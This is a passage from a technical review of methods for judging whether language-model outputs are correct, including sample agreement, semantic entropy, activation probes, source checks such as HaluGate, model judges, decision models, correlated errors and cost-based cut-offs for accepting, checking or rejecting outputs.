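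If the model gives 60% to the digit 9 and 40% to the digit 7, the score is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87. Fine-tuning the model to state its confidence better raised the AUROC of this score from 0.836 to 0.877 on questions like those in training. The method needs access to token probabilities, so it lacks the main advantage of asking the model for a number, which is that no such access is needed.

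### Agreement across repeated samples

If a model answers the same question differently each time, most of those answers must be wrong. A system can therefore use agreement between answers as a confidence score. It collects *k* answers, counts how many match the most common one, and divides by *k*. If seven out of ten answers match, the score is 0.7.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Without Training*, use agreement to decide whether to keep the answer of a small local model or defer to a stronger model in the cloud. Their system, CARGO, works as follows:

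1. It asks the local model the same question under differently worded instructions, such as "be concise" or "verify the result". Random sampling would also vary the answers, but it can lower their quality.
2. After each answer, it updates a range of plausible values for the true level of agreement, and stops once that range is narrow enough.
3. It keeps the most common answer if agreement is high and tends to call the cloud model if agreement is low. A short trial run sets the dividing point so that the cloud receives the intended share of questions.

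Stopping sampling early saves computation on easy questions. With no prior information, ten identical answers give a 95% range of about 0.72 to 1.00 for the true agreement rate. Ten answers split five to five give a wider range of about 0.23 to 0.77, so the system has to sample more answers.

CARGO answered 87.3% of a set of mathematics problems correctly with Qwen2.5-3B as the local model and 30% of the questions going to the cloud. Choosing the 30% at random gave 74.1%, choosing them by stated confidence gave 80.6%, and using a separately trained router gave 80.8%. CARGO also led in most other combinations of model and task. Some of its lead may come from keeping the most common of several answers, which often improves accuracy even without routing. The comparison matches the methods only on cloud use and doesn't count the computation needed for the extra local answers.

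The advantage was smaller for local models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. On some tasks, agreement was hardly better than choosing at random. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to weak models repeating the same wrong answer.

### Semantic entropy

Agreement is easy to count when answers are numbers or letters. In free text, "in 1932" and "it opened in 1932" look different but mean the same. Semantic entropy deals with this by first grouping the sampled answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language-inference program can judge. If *p*_c is the share of answers in group *c*, then

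$$H=-\sum_{c}p_c\ln p_c$$

Suppose a model answers a question about when a bridge opened ten times. Seven answers mean 1932, two mean 1930 and one means 1923. Then

$$H=-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.80$$

If all ten sentences meant 1932, *H* would be 0. A program that compared only the wording would put ten differently worded sentences into ten groups and calculate an entropy of 2.30, even if every sentence gave the same year.

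The measure also reflects how the minority answers are spread. A split of seven to three gives 0.61, while seven to one to one to one gives 0.94, although agreement is 0.7 in both cases. Comparing the answers adds computation, since ten answers form 45 pairs. Answers can also be grouped incorrectly, especially long ones that agree on some points and differ on others.

### Errors that repeat every time

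Agreement and semantic entropy both measure how much a model's answers vary, so they can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample. If a model misreads a line of a table the same way every time, all its samples contain the same wrong figure, and the answer receives the best possible score.

More samples help only if the error varies between samples. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer with probability *q* in each independent sample. The chance that *k* samples all repeat it is *q*^k. For *q* = 0.7 and eight samples, this is about 6%, so sampling nearly always reveals some disagreement. For *q* = 0.99 it is 92%, and even 50 samples would all repeat the error 61% of the time.

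In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on models from 2024. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, because self-consistent errors have an entropy of about zero, which a right answer can match but can hardly go below. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

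Newer models also repeat wrong answers consistently. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested three models, including Qwen3-8B, on FinQA, a set of questions that require calculations from company filings. When eight further samples all agreed with an answer, it was still wrong 15 to 23% of the time, depending on the model. In the cerebral ischaemia study, GPT-5.5 Thinking gave nearly the same risk categories when Ay and colleagues repeated the assessments, so checking for agreement would have revealed few of its errors.

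### Probes

A probe bypasses the model's output. While a model writes, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Wang averages the activations over the answer at a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, which gives a single vector *h*. A simple classifier then computes

$$\text{score}=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights *w* and *b* come from training on answers already marked right or wrong. A trained probe adds one multiplication of two vectors per answer, while self-verification needs another pass through the model and eight-sample agreement needs eight more answers. But only someone who runs the model can read its activations, which rules out most commercial services.

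Wang then asked how many errors a reviewer would find by reading the 20% of FinQA answers that each signal ranked as most doubtful. "Confidently wrong" answers are wrong answers that all eight further samples agreed on. The output signals are self-verification and a trained combination of self-verification and token probabilities. For confidently wrong answers, the last column covers both the main probe and one that reads the activations before the model starts to answer.

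| Model | All errors, best output signal | All errors, main probe | Confidently wrong, output signals | Confidently wrong, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 45% | 23–25% | 38–40% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% | 44% | 22% | 33–34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 38% | 7–11% | 26–30% |

Probes caught 26 to 40% of the confidently wrong answers, while the output signals caught 7 to 25%. Random selection would catch 20%. The output signals were therefore barely better than random selection at catching these errors for two models and clearly worse for Llama-3.1-8B, because a reviewer following them would check visibly uncertain answers instead.

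For Llama-3.1-8B the probe gave no overall gain. It detected more of the confidently wrong answers, but these made up only about 13% of that model's errors, compared with about 62% for Qwen3-8B. Most of Llama's wrong answers already varied from sample to sample, so the output signals could detect them. Before adding a probe, a team could take some questions the model is known to get wrong, sample several answers to each, and see how many of the errors repeat.

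The probes were best at finding calculation mistakes and wrong signs, where their AUROC among confident answers was 0.70 to 0.81, compared with 0.47 to 0.61 for the combined output signals. The probe that read the activations before the answer was nearly as good overall on confident answers, so much of what probes detect is probably the difficulty of the question. Some of what they detect is also superficial, since a probe trained on a network with random weights still reached an AUROC of 0.625, making 0.625 a fairer baseline than 0.5.

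Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, tested activation classifiers on a wider range of tasks. Because good calibration does not guarantee that a signal separates right outputs from wrong ones, they devised their own measure, EURO. It counts the right outputs a signal trusts (*T*) and the wrong ones it declines to trust (*D*) at a cut-off *u*, and compares the result with a perfect signal. If there are *R* right outputs and *W* wrong ones,

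$$\text{EURO}(u)=\frac{(1-u)T+uD}{(1-u)R+uW}$$

The overall score averages this over all cut-offs from 0 to 1. A perfect signal scores 1, but when half the outputs are right, a signal that gives every output 0.5 still scores 0.75, so small differences in score matter more than they seem to.

Across six models, the best ACUTE classifier scored 0.83 on multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.79 for recalibrated token probabilities. On tool calls, where the model has to write a correct command for another program, the scores were 0.88 and 0.78. On summaries of scientific papers they were nearly equal, at 0.78 and 0.77. The summaries may be a poor test, because Subramani and colleagues counted a summary as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words.

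Probes can also miss self-consistent errors, which a model makes repeatedly. All the signals Tan and colleagues tested did worse on these errors, although probes held up best. Adding the activations of a second model that read the same answer helped. For Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, adding a probe on Llama-3.1-70B raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.879. Different models often fail on different questions. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

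A probe may also work only for the task it was trained on. When Wang trained one on FinQA and used it on another set of financial questions, or did the reverse, AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, usually below that of the output signals. A company that moves from one kind of report to another would therefore need newly marked answers, though perhaps not many. On tool calls, most of the ACUTE classifiers did better with 25 training examples than recalibrated token probabilities did with 1,000.

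## Checks that look outside the answering model

Most signals from the answering model itself are poor at detecting errors that the model repeats in every sample. An outside check compares the output with something else, such as a rule, a source document or another model's answer, and needs no access to the model's internals. The properties it can certify depend on what it uses for comparison.

### Fixed rules

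A fixed rule is a short program that tests one property of an output. A schema rule tests the output's form, such as whether a dose is a positive number with a unit. An arithmetic rule might add up the items and tax on a receipt and compare the sum with the total. An existence rule looks up a cited article or court case in a catalogue. These rules take almost no compute, give the same result every time, and let a reviewer see where the problem is.

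Failing a rule is usually good evidence of an error, but passing one is much weaker evidence that the output is correct. GPT-4o wrongly extracted 25 mg a day from "take 1/2 tablet (50 mg)", which would pass any schema rule because it is a well-formed and plausible dose. A rule that the extracted number must appear in the prescription would flag this error, but it would also flag a correct 100 mg a day calculated from two 50 mg tablets.

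Rules that only check whether a cited source exists have a similar gap. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support, and a catalogue lookup would pass those citations.

### HaluGate and tests against a source

To assign a claim's evidence status (supported, contradicted or neither), a system needs a classifier that reads both the claim and its source. This classification task is called natural language inference. The classifier can check whether an output agrees with its source, but not whether the source is right.

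HaluGate, built by the open-source project vLLM, applies this test to answers that draw on a tool, such as a database lookup. Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. The tool returns "1887-1889" and a height of 330 metres, but the model answers that the tower dates from 1950 and is 500 metres tall. HaluGate processes the answer as follows:

1. A small classifier reads the prompt and decides whether it calls for factual checking. A question about a building does, while a request for a poem does not. Prompts that need no checking skip the remaining steps. This classifier takes about 12 milliseconds and was right on 96.4% of validation prompts.
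2. If the prompt is factual but no tool result is available, HaluGate marks the answer as unverified and stops.
3. Otherwise, a second classifier reads the tool result, the question and the answer, and scores each token of the answer for lack of support. It flags tokens above a cut-off, 0.8 by default, and joins neighbouring ones into spans. Here the spans are "1950" and "500 meters".
4. An inference model compares each span with the tool result. It marks a contradicted span as an error and a merely unsupported one as unverifiable. If the tool result does support the span, it removes the flag.

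The operator can set HaluGate to block a flagged answer, add a warning to it, or only log the problem. HaluGate can also attach the warning as a machine-readable label, which another program could use to send the answer to a reviewer. The full check typically takes 76 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. According to vLLM, a GPT-4 judge takes 2 to 5 seconds and costs $0.01 to $0.03 per request.

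The token classifier in the third step is the weak point. On its own, it misses nearly half of the hallucinated content, and about a third of its flags are false. The inference model can remove false flags, but it checks only flagged spans, so it cannot catch errors that the token classifier missed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers contain an unsupported claim and the same miss rate applies to whole answers. Even if the fourth step never made a mistake, about 48 of those 100 answers would pass, and the error rate would fall only from 10% among all answers to about 5% among unflagged ones.

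vLLM also tried training one model to find unsupported tokens and name the type of error at the same time. Its F1 was 21.7%, compared with 59% for the classifier that only finds them.

### Language models as judges

A second language model can assess qualities that are hard to express as a rule, such as whether a reply to a patient conveys the right urgency. It reads the output and some written criteria, then returns a verdict. A favourable verdict shows only that another model found the output acceptable. vLLM lists several known biases of models used as judges, which can favour an answer because of its position, length or similarity to their own style.

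Judges can also give different verdicts on the same request. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) sent some requests twice to each of three inexpensive judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). Depending on the judge, 86.2% to 92.6% of the verdicts stayed the same. An output near the borderline may therefore pass or fail by chance.

The full study covers 5,003 existing human judgments in nine sets, on material that includes chemistry answers, learners' essays and chatbot replies about health. Seven sets mostly use ordered levels, such as grades from 1 to 5, and on all seven the automatic judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Their agreement may therefore reflect a standard that people don't share. A team that wants to use a judge needs to compare it with human verdicts on the kind of output the team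 works with.

### Decision models

Decision models such as GLiDE, which give probabilities instead of text, can also act as outside checks. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), TypeSafe released Jev, the first model sold as a decision model, in early access on September 15, 2026. Jev can choose among named options, rate something on a scale, or give the probability of "yes". A developer can ask it whether a passage supports a sentence and use the answer directly as a routing signal.

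An ordinary language model can do the same job without further training. Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, number the options and begin the model's reply with "Best answer:" and an opening bracket. They then calculate how likely the model is to continue with each option's number and a closing bracket. If *x* is the prompt and *c*_k is the continuation for option *k*, the probability of that option is

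$$P(k\mid x)=\frac{p(c_k\mid x)}{\sum_{j}p(c_j\mid x)}$$

The closing bracket keeps option 1 distinct from option 12. With answers read this way, the small open model Qwen3.5-4B got 81.4% of 231 test questions right. Fine-tuning all its weights lowered this to 80.1%, while training a small set of added weights raised it to 84.0%. Fine-tuning improved a smaller model much more, raising its accuracy at sorting bank customers' queries into 77 categories from 22.2% to 60.5%.

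Other developers alter the model itself. In an ordinary language model, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Allahyar and colleagues removed this restriction from some layers of GLiDE so that the context, question and options could all draw on one another. They then trained GLiDE, which answers in a single pass, to imitate a teacher model that can reason before answering. This gives GLiDE some of the benefit of reasoning. If the teacher was at least 80% confident without reasoning, the training target was its immediate probabilities. Otherwise, the target was the average of its probabilities with and without reasoning. For example, if the teacher gave an option a probability of 0.6 without reasoning and 0.9 with it, the target was 0.75.

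TypeSafe has not published Jev's design. Demir reports that the company uses a form of reinforcement learning that optimises the probabilities against actual outcomes.

Decision models are cheap enough for a system to check every output. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and its output is free. It made all 5,003 judgments in the rubric study for about six cents in 29 seconds, while the language model judges cost 29 to 325 times as much and took 30 to 220 times as long. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev's accuracy with each judge's on each set. Of the 27 comparisons, Jev was significantly better in four and significantly worse in four.

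### High confidence without relevant information

The probabilities a decision model gives its options add up to 1, even if none of the options is right. Suppose an ordinary model gives option A a probability of 0.009, option B 0.001, and everything else it might write 0.99. The formula above turns these into 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The 0.9 means that the model is nine times as likely to write A as B, but it is easy to mistake for a 90% chance that A is right.

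In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) tested Jev and d1, a decision model from Liquid AI, on lists with no correct option. Both models chose an option every time, and their mean confidence ranged from 0.49 to 0.87 across models and tasks. Demir also cites an audit by Shankaranarayana, Runje and Jannink, which found that Jev's confidence can stay high when the input contains nothing relevant to the answer.

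Out-of-date information causes a similar problem. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tested models on synthetic logs, some of which came with a stale summary. The AUROC of the models' confidence was 0.68 to 0.93 for detecting errors they made themselves, but 0.18 to 0.66 for errors that came from the summary. For seven of the 11 models, the second figure was worse than chance, so a confidence cut-off cannot be relied on to catch errors that come from a bad source.

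One possible remedy is to give the model the option of handing the question to a stronger model. On real tasks, Jev chose this option for only 3 of its 40 errors. For all but one of the models tested, deferring the same share of questions by a confidence cut-off instead gave higher accuracy on the remaining questions.

A low probability can mislead too. Munot gave models five identical copies of a correct option, each of which should have received a probability of 0.20. The average gap between the highest and lowest probabilities was 17 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model and task. If several options can be right, a policy that discards those with low probabilities will lose some of the right ones. Asking a separate yes/no question about each option avoids forcing the probabilities to sum to 1, but in eight of nine comparisons it identified the complete set of right options less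 often than applying a probability cut-off to the list did.

### An evaluation on clinical trials

Confidence can still be a useful signal when the source contains the answer. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, October 2026) tests a model that reads reports of randomised trials. Given an article, a treatment, what the trial compared it with and an outcome, the model gives probabilities that the outcome significantly increased, significantly decreased or did not differ significantly. A reviewer could use the model to check what a generated summary claims about a trial.

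The model is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B-Base, small enough to run on a laptop. Li registered four criteria for the model's calibration and performance before it made any test predictions, and it met all four. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on average.

The test had 1,218 questions about 333 articles, and the model answered 89 questions (7.3%) incorrectly. Accepting the 80% of answers with the highest confidence left 25 errors in 975 answers, or 2.6%. The other 243 answers contained 64 errors, so a person checking them would find an error in about one in four. The 25 accepted errors were 28% of all the errors.

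Li also registered this analysis in advance, as a secondary one, but calculated no margin of error for the 2.6%. The most confident 35% of answers (427) contained no errors. Such answers could still sometimes be wrong, because with a true error rate of 0.7%, a set of 427 independent answers would contain no errors about one time in 20.

Without the article, the model's macro-F1 fell from 0.925 to 0.438, so its answers depend on the text. It handles comparisons less reliably. When Li swapped the treatment and the comparison in the question, an answer of "increased" should usually have become "decreased", and vice versa, but only 67% of such answers changed direction. The model might therefore miss a summary that confuses the two groups. The test answers have been public for years, so the underlying model may have been trained on some of them.

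### When two models make the same mistake

An agreement rule accepts an output only if a second model gives the same answer. The rule is simple, and in Demir's trial on legal citations it cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4%. It works less well when the second model often makes the same mistakes as the first.

Li's counts give one estimate. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model that read the same articles, was wrong on 152 of the 1,218 questions. If its errors were independent of the small model's, it would have been wrong on about 11 of the small model's 89 errors. It was actually wrong on 52. Both models were right on 1,029 questions, so an agreement rule would have an error rate of up to 4.8%, against about 1% under independence. (The true figure could be lower, because with three possible answers the two models can be wrong in different ways.)

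Rao and Callison-Burch found the same problem among judges. Their main runs in September 2026 used Jev, and in October they added the Decider, a decision model from Perplexity. On the chatbot replies about health, where physicians had decided whether each reply met a given criterion, the three language model judges repeated 43.6% of the Decider's errors when it gave a probability of "yes" and 46.7% when it chose among options. If the errors were independent, the expected figure would be 25.6%, based on how often each judge gave the same wrong answer in comparable cases. The judges repeated more of Jev's errors, 55.8% and 58.4%, compared with about 27% expected.

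The effect on an agreement rule follows from three numbers. Let *e* be the share of the first model's outputs that are wrong, *r* the share of these errors that the second model repeats, and *a* the share of right outputs that it agrees with. Then

$$\text{selective risk}=\frac{er}{er+(1-e)a}$$

The repeat rate *r* is also the rule's false acceptance rate, because the rule accepts exactly the errors that the second model repeats. Suppose the first model makes 1,000 yes/no judgments and gets 280 wrong, which is close to the Decider's error rate on the health replies. Suppose also that the second model agrees with 90% of the 720 correct judgments, or 648.

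| Share of errors repeated | Wrong outputs accepted | All outputs accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26%, as expected under independence | 73 | 721 | 10.1% |
| 45%, as for the Decider | 126 | 774 | 16.3% |
| 57%, as for Jev | 160 | 808 | 19.8% |

A team that assumed independence would expect an error rate of about 10% but get 16% with the Decider's repeat rate. The rule would accept 73% more wrong outputs than planned. It would also accept more outputs overall, which could look like an improvement to anyone who monitored only coverage.

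The study's counts for one pair of models fit this calculation. The Decider and Gemini were both right on 260 of 406 health judgments and both wrong on 51. An agreement rule would accept these 311 judgments, of which 16.4% were wrong. Gemini alone was wrong on 20.4% of all 406. The rule would send the other 95 judgments to a reviewer to lower the error rate by four percentage points.

Shared errors are even more common where the first model is confident. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 most confident errors that Jev made on each of the seven sets with ordered levels. The language model judges repeated Jev's answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these errors, against 50.3% expected. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. A vote among the three judges gave Jev's wrong answer on 82 of the 84 errors. A second model therefore adds little protection against the errors that a confidence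 cut-off lets through.

Some of these "errors" may be defensible, since raters had disagreed on 62 of the 72 confident Jev errors that had ratings from several people. The health replies are stronger evidence, because the physicians were unanimous on 11 of the 12 confident errors sampled there.

The number of possible answers also affects how often two models make the same error. Two models that are both wrong on a yes/no question must give the same answer, but on an open question they can give different wrong answers. This may help explain why Tan and colleagues found so little overlap between the consistent errors of Llama and Qwen models on open questions.

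Shared errors also limit what a system gains by deferring doubtful outputs to a second model. On the outputs it defers, the combined system gives the same answers as the second model would alone. Any difference in accuracy therefore comes from the outputs it keeps:

$$A_{\text{combined}}-A_{\text{second}}=s\,(K_{\text{first}}-K_{\text{second}})$$

Here *A* is accuracy on all outputs, *s* is the share of outputs kept, and *K* is each model's accuracy on the kept outputs. If both models are wrong on the same outputs, the difference in brackets is close to zero. In the rubric study, no combination that started with Jev and deferred to one of the three inexpensive judges beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even with the cut-off chosen on the test data. But on seven of the nine sets, a combination tuned to match the best language model judge cost less than half as much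 as that judge.

Models may share errors because they were trained on similar data, or even on each other's outputs. Perplexity's training code for the Decider uses labels written by GPT-5.6 Sol, which is from the same family as one of the three judges. Choosing a model from another company therefore does not guarantee independent errors. A team can measure how often a second model repeats the first model's errors by collecting outputs the first is known to have got wrong and counting how many the second also accepts. If the rate is high, an arithmetic rule or a lookup in the source may catch more of the remaining errors than a third model would.

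## Choosing cut-offs from the costs of error and checking

Someone must choose cut-offs before a score can determine an action. Ali and colleagues chose the cut-off in their orthopaedic rule by trying different values. A team that can put a number on how undesirable each error, check and lost answer is can calculate its cut-offs instead.

### The cheapest action for each probability

Suppose an output has probability *p* of being right. Let *A* be the cost of accepting a wrong output, *R* the cost of rejecting a right one, and *V* the cost of a check. Assume for now that the check is perfect, so that it passes every right output and stops every wrong one, and that a wrong output costs nothing more once the system stops it. The expected costs are

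$$\text{accept: }(1-p)A \qquad\qquad \text{reject: }pR \qquad\qquad \text{check: }V$$

Accepting costs no more than checking if *p* is at least 1 − *V*/*A*. Rejecting costs no more than checking if *p* is at most *V*/*R*. Between these two cut-offs, checking is the cheapest action. This band exists only if

$$V<\frac{AR}{A+R}$$

If a check costs more than that, it is never worthwhile, and the policy needs only one cut-off. It accepts outputs whose estimated reliability is above *A*/(*A* + *R*) and rejects those below it.

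If accepting a wrong output costs *A* = 100, rejecting a correct one costs *R* = 10 and checking costs *V* = 4, the policy is to reject outputs whose estimated probability of being correct, *p*, is up to 0.40, accept those with *p* of at least 0.96 and check the rest. At *p* = 0.90, the expected cost is 10 for accepting, 9 for rejecting and 4 for checking. Checking would be worthwhile for some outputs as long as it cost less than about 9.1.

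Under these formulas, drug doses and ward names need very different cut-offs. If a wrong dose costs 500 and the other costs stay the same, the policy accepts a dose only when its estimated reliability is at least 0.992. If a wrong ward name costs 5, a check is worth at most 3.3, which is less than it costs, so the policy never checks ward names and accepts them from 0.33.

### When the check makes mistakes

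Real checks miss some errors and turn away some right outputs. Let *m* be the share of wrong outputs that the check passes and *f* the share of right outputs that it turns away. The expected cost of checking becomes

$$V+(1-p)mA+pfR$$

and the checking band now runs from

$$p_{\text{low}}=\frac{V+mA}{mA+(1-f)R} \qquad\text{to}\qquad p_{\text{high}}=\frac{(1-m)A-V}{(1-m)A+fR}$$

With *m* = 20% and *f* = 5%, the band shrinks from 0.40–0.96 to about 0.81–0.94.

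| Probability of being right | Accept | Reject | Perfect check | Imperfect check | Cheapest with perfect check | Cheapest with imperfect check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80 | 2 | 4 | 20.1 | Reject | Reject |
| 0.50 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 14.3 | Check | Reject |
| 0.70 | 30 | 7 | 4 | 10.4 | Check | Reject |
| 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | Check | Check |
| 0.95 | 5 | 9.5 | 4 | 5.5 | Check | Accept |
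| 0.98 | 2 | 9.8 | 4 | 4.9 | Accept | Accept |

The lower cut-off doubles because many doubtful outputs are wrong and the check misses some of these errors. At *p* = 0.50, half the outputs are wrong and the check misses a fifth of those at a cost of 100 each, which adds 10 to the average cost of checking. Rejecting lets no errors through and costs only 5. The upper cut-off moves much less because few outputs near it are wrong. Missed errors account for nearly all of the narrowing of the band. If the check caught every error but still turned away 5% of right outputs, the band would be about 0.42 to 0.96.

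Doctors use the same formulas to decide whether to test a patient before treatment. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, trace them to work by Pauker and Kassirer in 1975 and 1980. Treating the patient corresponds to accepting an output, and having the disease corresponds to the output being right. The doctor neither tests nor treats if the probability of disease is below the lower cut-off, and treats without testing if it is above the upper one. The range in which a test is worth doing is narrower when the test is more expensive or more harmful.

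The formulas also imply that an imperfect check is worth at most (1 − *m* − *f*) × *AR*/(*A* + *R*). In the example this is 6.8, against 9.1 for a perfect check. A second language model that repeats 57% of the first model's errors, as in the calculation for Jev, and disputes 10% of the right outputs is worth at most 3.0. It may still be worth using because its price is low, but a check that weak would not justify a person's time.

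This assumes the check's failure rates are the same at every score. Rao and Callison-Burch found that language model judges repeated the first model's confident errors especially often, so the upper end of the band may be even lower for such judges.

People who correct outputs instead of only passing or stopping them need a slightly different calculation. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) assumes that a field has a fixed probability *r* of being wrong after review, whatever its score was before. Review then costs less than accepting if

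$$p<1-r-\frac{V}{A}$$

If reviewers leave 2% of fields wrong, the cut-off in the example falls from 0.96 to 0.94. Sending them fields that are 99% reliable would double the error rate, because reviewers also introduce mistakes.

### The two-threshold theorem

The costs above apply to one output at a time. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, proved that two cut-offs are also the best policy for a whole population of outputs. In their setting, a cheap check gives each output a score *W* between 0 and 1, and an expensive check establishes whether the output is right. They look for the policy that minimises

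$$\text{check rate}+\lambda_1\times\text{false acceptance rate}+\lambda_2\times\text{false rejection rate}$$

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how heavily each kind of error counts against a check.

The theorem states that if the cheap score is perfectly calibrated, no policy based on that score alone does better than one that rejects below a lower threshold, accepts above an upper one and uses the expensive check in between. The proof compares the costs of the three actions at each score. As the score rises, the cost of accepting falls linearly, the cost of rejecting rises linearly and the cost of checking stays constant, so each action can have the lowest cost only over one unbroken range of scores.

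The best achievable cost is the average of the cheapest option over all outputs:

$$C^{*}=\text{average of }\min\bigl(a(1-W),\;bW,\;1\bigr),\qquad\text{where } a=\frac{\lambda_1}{\alpha_0}\ \text{ and }\ b=\frac{\lambda_2}{\alpha_1}$$

Here α₀ is the share of outputs that are wrong and α₁ is the share that are right. They appear because λ₁ and λ₂ apply to error rates, while *A* and *R* apply to single errors. The formula measures costs in multiples of the price of one check, so *a* is *A*/*V* and *b* is *R*/*V*. In the example, *a* is 25 and *b* is 2.5, which give the same cut-offs of 0.40 and 0.96.

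Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that their policy uses only the score, not the content of the question and answer. If a dose and a ward name had the same score, the policy would treat them alike, so a hospital would need to run a separate policy for each.

### Why calibration is not enough

A signal that gives every output the same score can be perfectly calibrated, like the constant 0.815 for GLiDE's answers, but it is expensive to act on because the policy has to treat all outputs alike. If 800 of 1,000 outputs are right and every output scores 0.80, the cheapest option with the costs in the example is to check every one, for a total of 4,000.

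Suppose another signal gives 700 outputs a score of 0.99, 200 a score of 0.50 and 100 a score of 0.07. It is also perfectly calibrated, and 800 outputs are still right. The policy accepts the first group at an expected cost of 700, checks the second for 800 and rejects the third at an expected cost of 70. The total is 1,570, less than half the previous total.

Kiyani and colleagues call this second property *sharpness*, meaning how often scores are close to 0 or 1. They measured it as the average distance from 0.5, which is at most 0.5. Their low-effort check, applied to a model's answers to mathematics problems, had a sharpness of 0.467 on easy problems and 0.358 on the hardest ones, where the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped more. Sharpness is useful only together with calibration, because a model whose confidence is always 95% has a sharpness of 0.45 however often it is wrong.

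Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, reports a signal that was calibrated but nearly useless. Gemma3-1B, a very small model, answered 25.5% of a set of science questions correctly, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 69 percentage points on average. Recalibration reduced the gap to 3 points, but the AUROC was only 0.516, so the recalibrated scores could hardly separate right answers from wrong ones. With the example's costs, a policy using these scores would probably reject nearly everything.

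### Scores in the wrong band

Miscalibration raises the average cost when it moves outputs across a cut-off. Suppose a model gives a group of outputs a score of 0.97, but only 85% of them are right. The policy accepts them at an average cost of 15, although checking would cost 4. If another group scores 0.35 but is 70% right, the policy rejects it at an average cost of 7 instead of checking it for 4. Overconfidence adds more cost in this example because accepting an error costs ten times as much as rejecting a right answer.

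An inaccurate score doesn't affect the decision if it falls in the same band as the true probability. For example, if the band for checking includes both 0.60 and 0.80, an output scored 0.60 is rightly checked even if its true probability is 0.80. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes the same point about Chow's rule for rejecting doubtful cases. If the cut-off is 0.80, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Calibration therefore matters most near the cut-offs, and the average calibration error over all scores may not reveal a problem there.

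To correct the scores, a team collects outputs that people have marked right or wrong and fits a function from the old scores to new ones. *Temperature scaling* uses a single number *T*:

$$\hat c=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{c}{1-c}\right)$$

where *c* is the old score and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). A value of *T* above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. With *T* = 2, a score of 0.97 becomes 0.85, which would move the overconfident group above into the checking band.

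Temperature scaling cannot move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. Shen proved that it therefore cannot calibrate a model that is always more than 50% confident but less than 50% accurate. For Gemma3-1B, it left a gap of 26 points. *Platt scaling* also adds a constant inside σ, so it can shift all the scores down. It reduced the gap to 3 points.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. It sorts the marked outputs by score and fits the non-decreasing step function that best matches how often they were right. Suppose three equally large groups scored 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 are right 60%, 75% and 70% of the time. The method merges the last two groups, giving new scores of 0.60, 0.725 and 0.725. A policy can no longer place a cut-off between outputs that now have the same score. In Shen's tests, isotonic regression reduced an average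 of 20.2 distinct scores to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one.

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) applied isotonic regression to five models' stated confidence on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 61–89 percentage points to 1.5–6. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well stated confidence predicts a model's ability to answer a question. Isotonic regression reduced the gap in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, and in the other two the gap was already under 2 points.

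Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) found in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* that as few as 50 marked examples can substantially improve results on mathematics problems. But the examples need to come from the same model and the same kind of task. A correction fitted to Llama-3.1-8B on easy problems reduced the model's gap on hard ones by 21 points, but one fitted on hard problems increased its gap on easy ones by 19 points. A correction fitted to a Qwen model increased Llama's gap on the easy problems by 46 points.

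Marked outputs must also come from all three bands. If a hospital learns only whether the outputs it checks are correct, it cannot tell whether the accepted ones are as reliable as their scores suggest. Kiyani and colleagues' online algorithm therefore checks a few confident outputs at random as it adjusts both thresholds. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends the algorithm to choose among several cheap checks.

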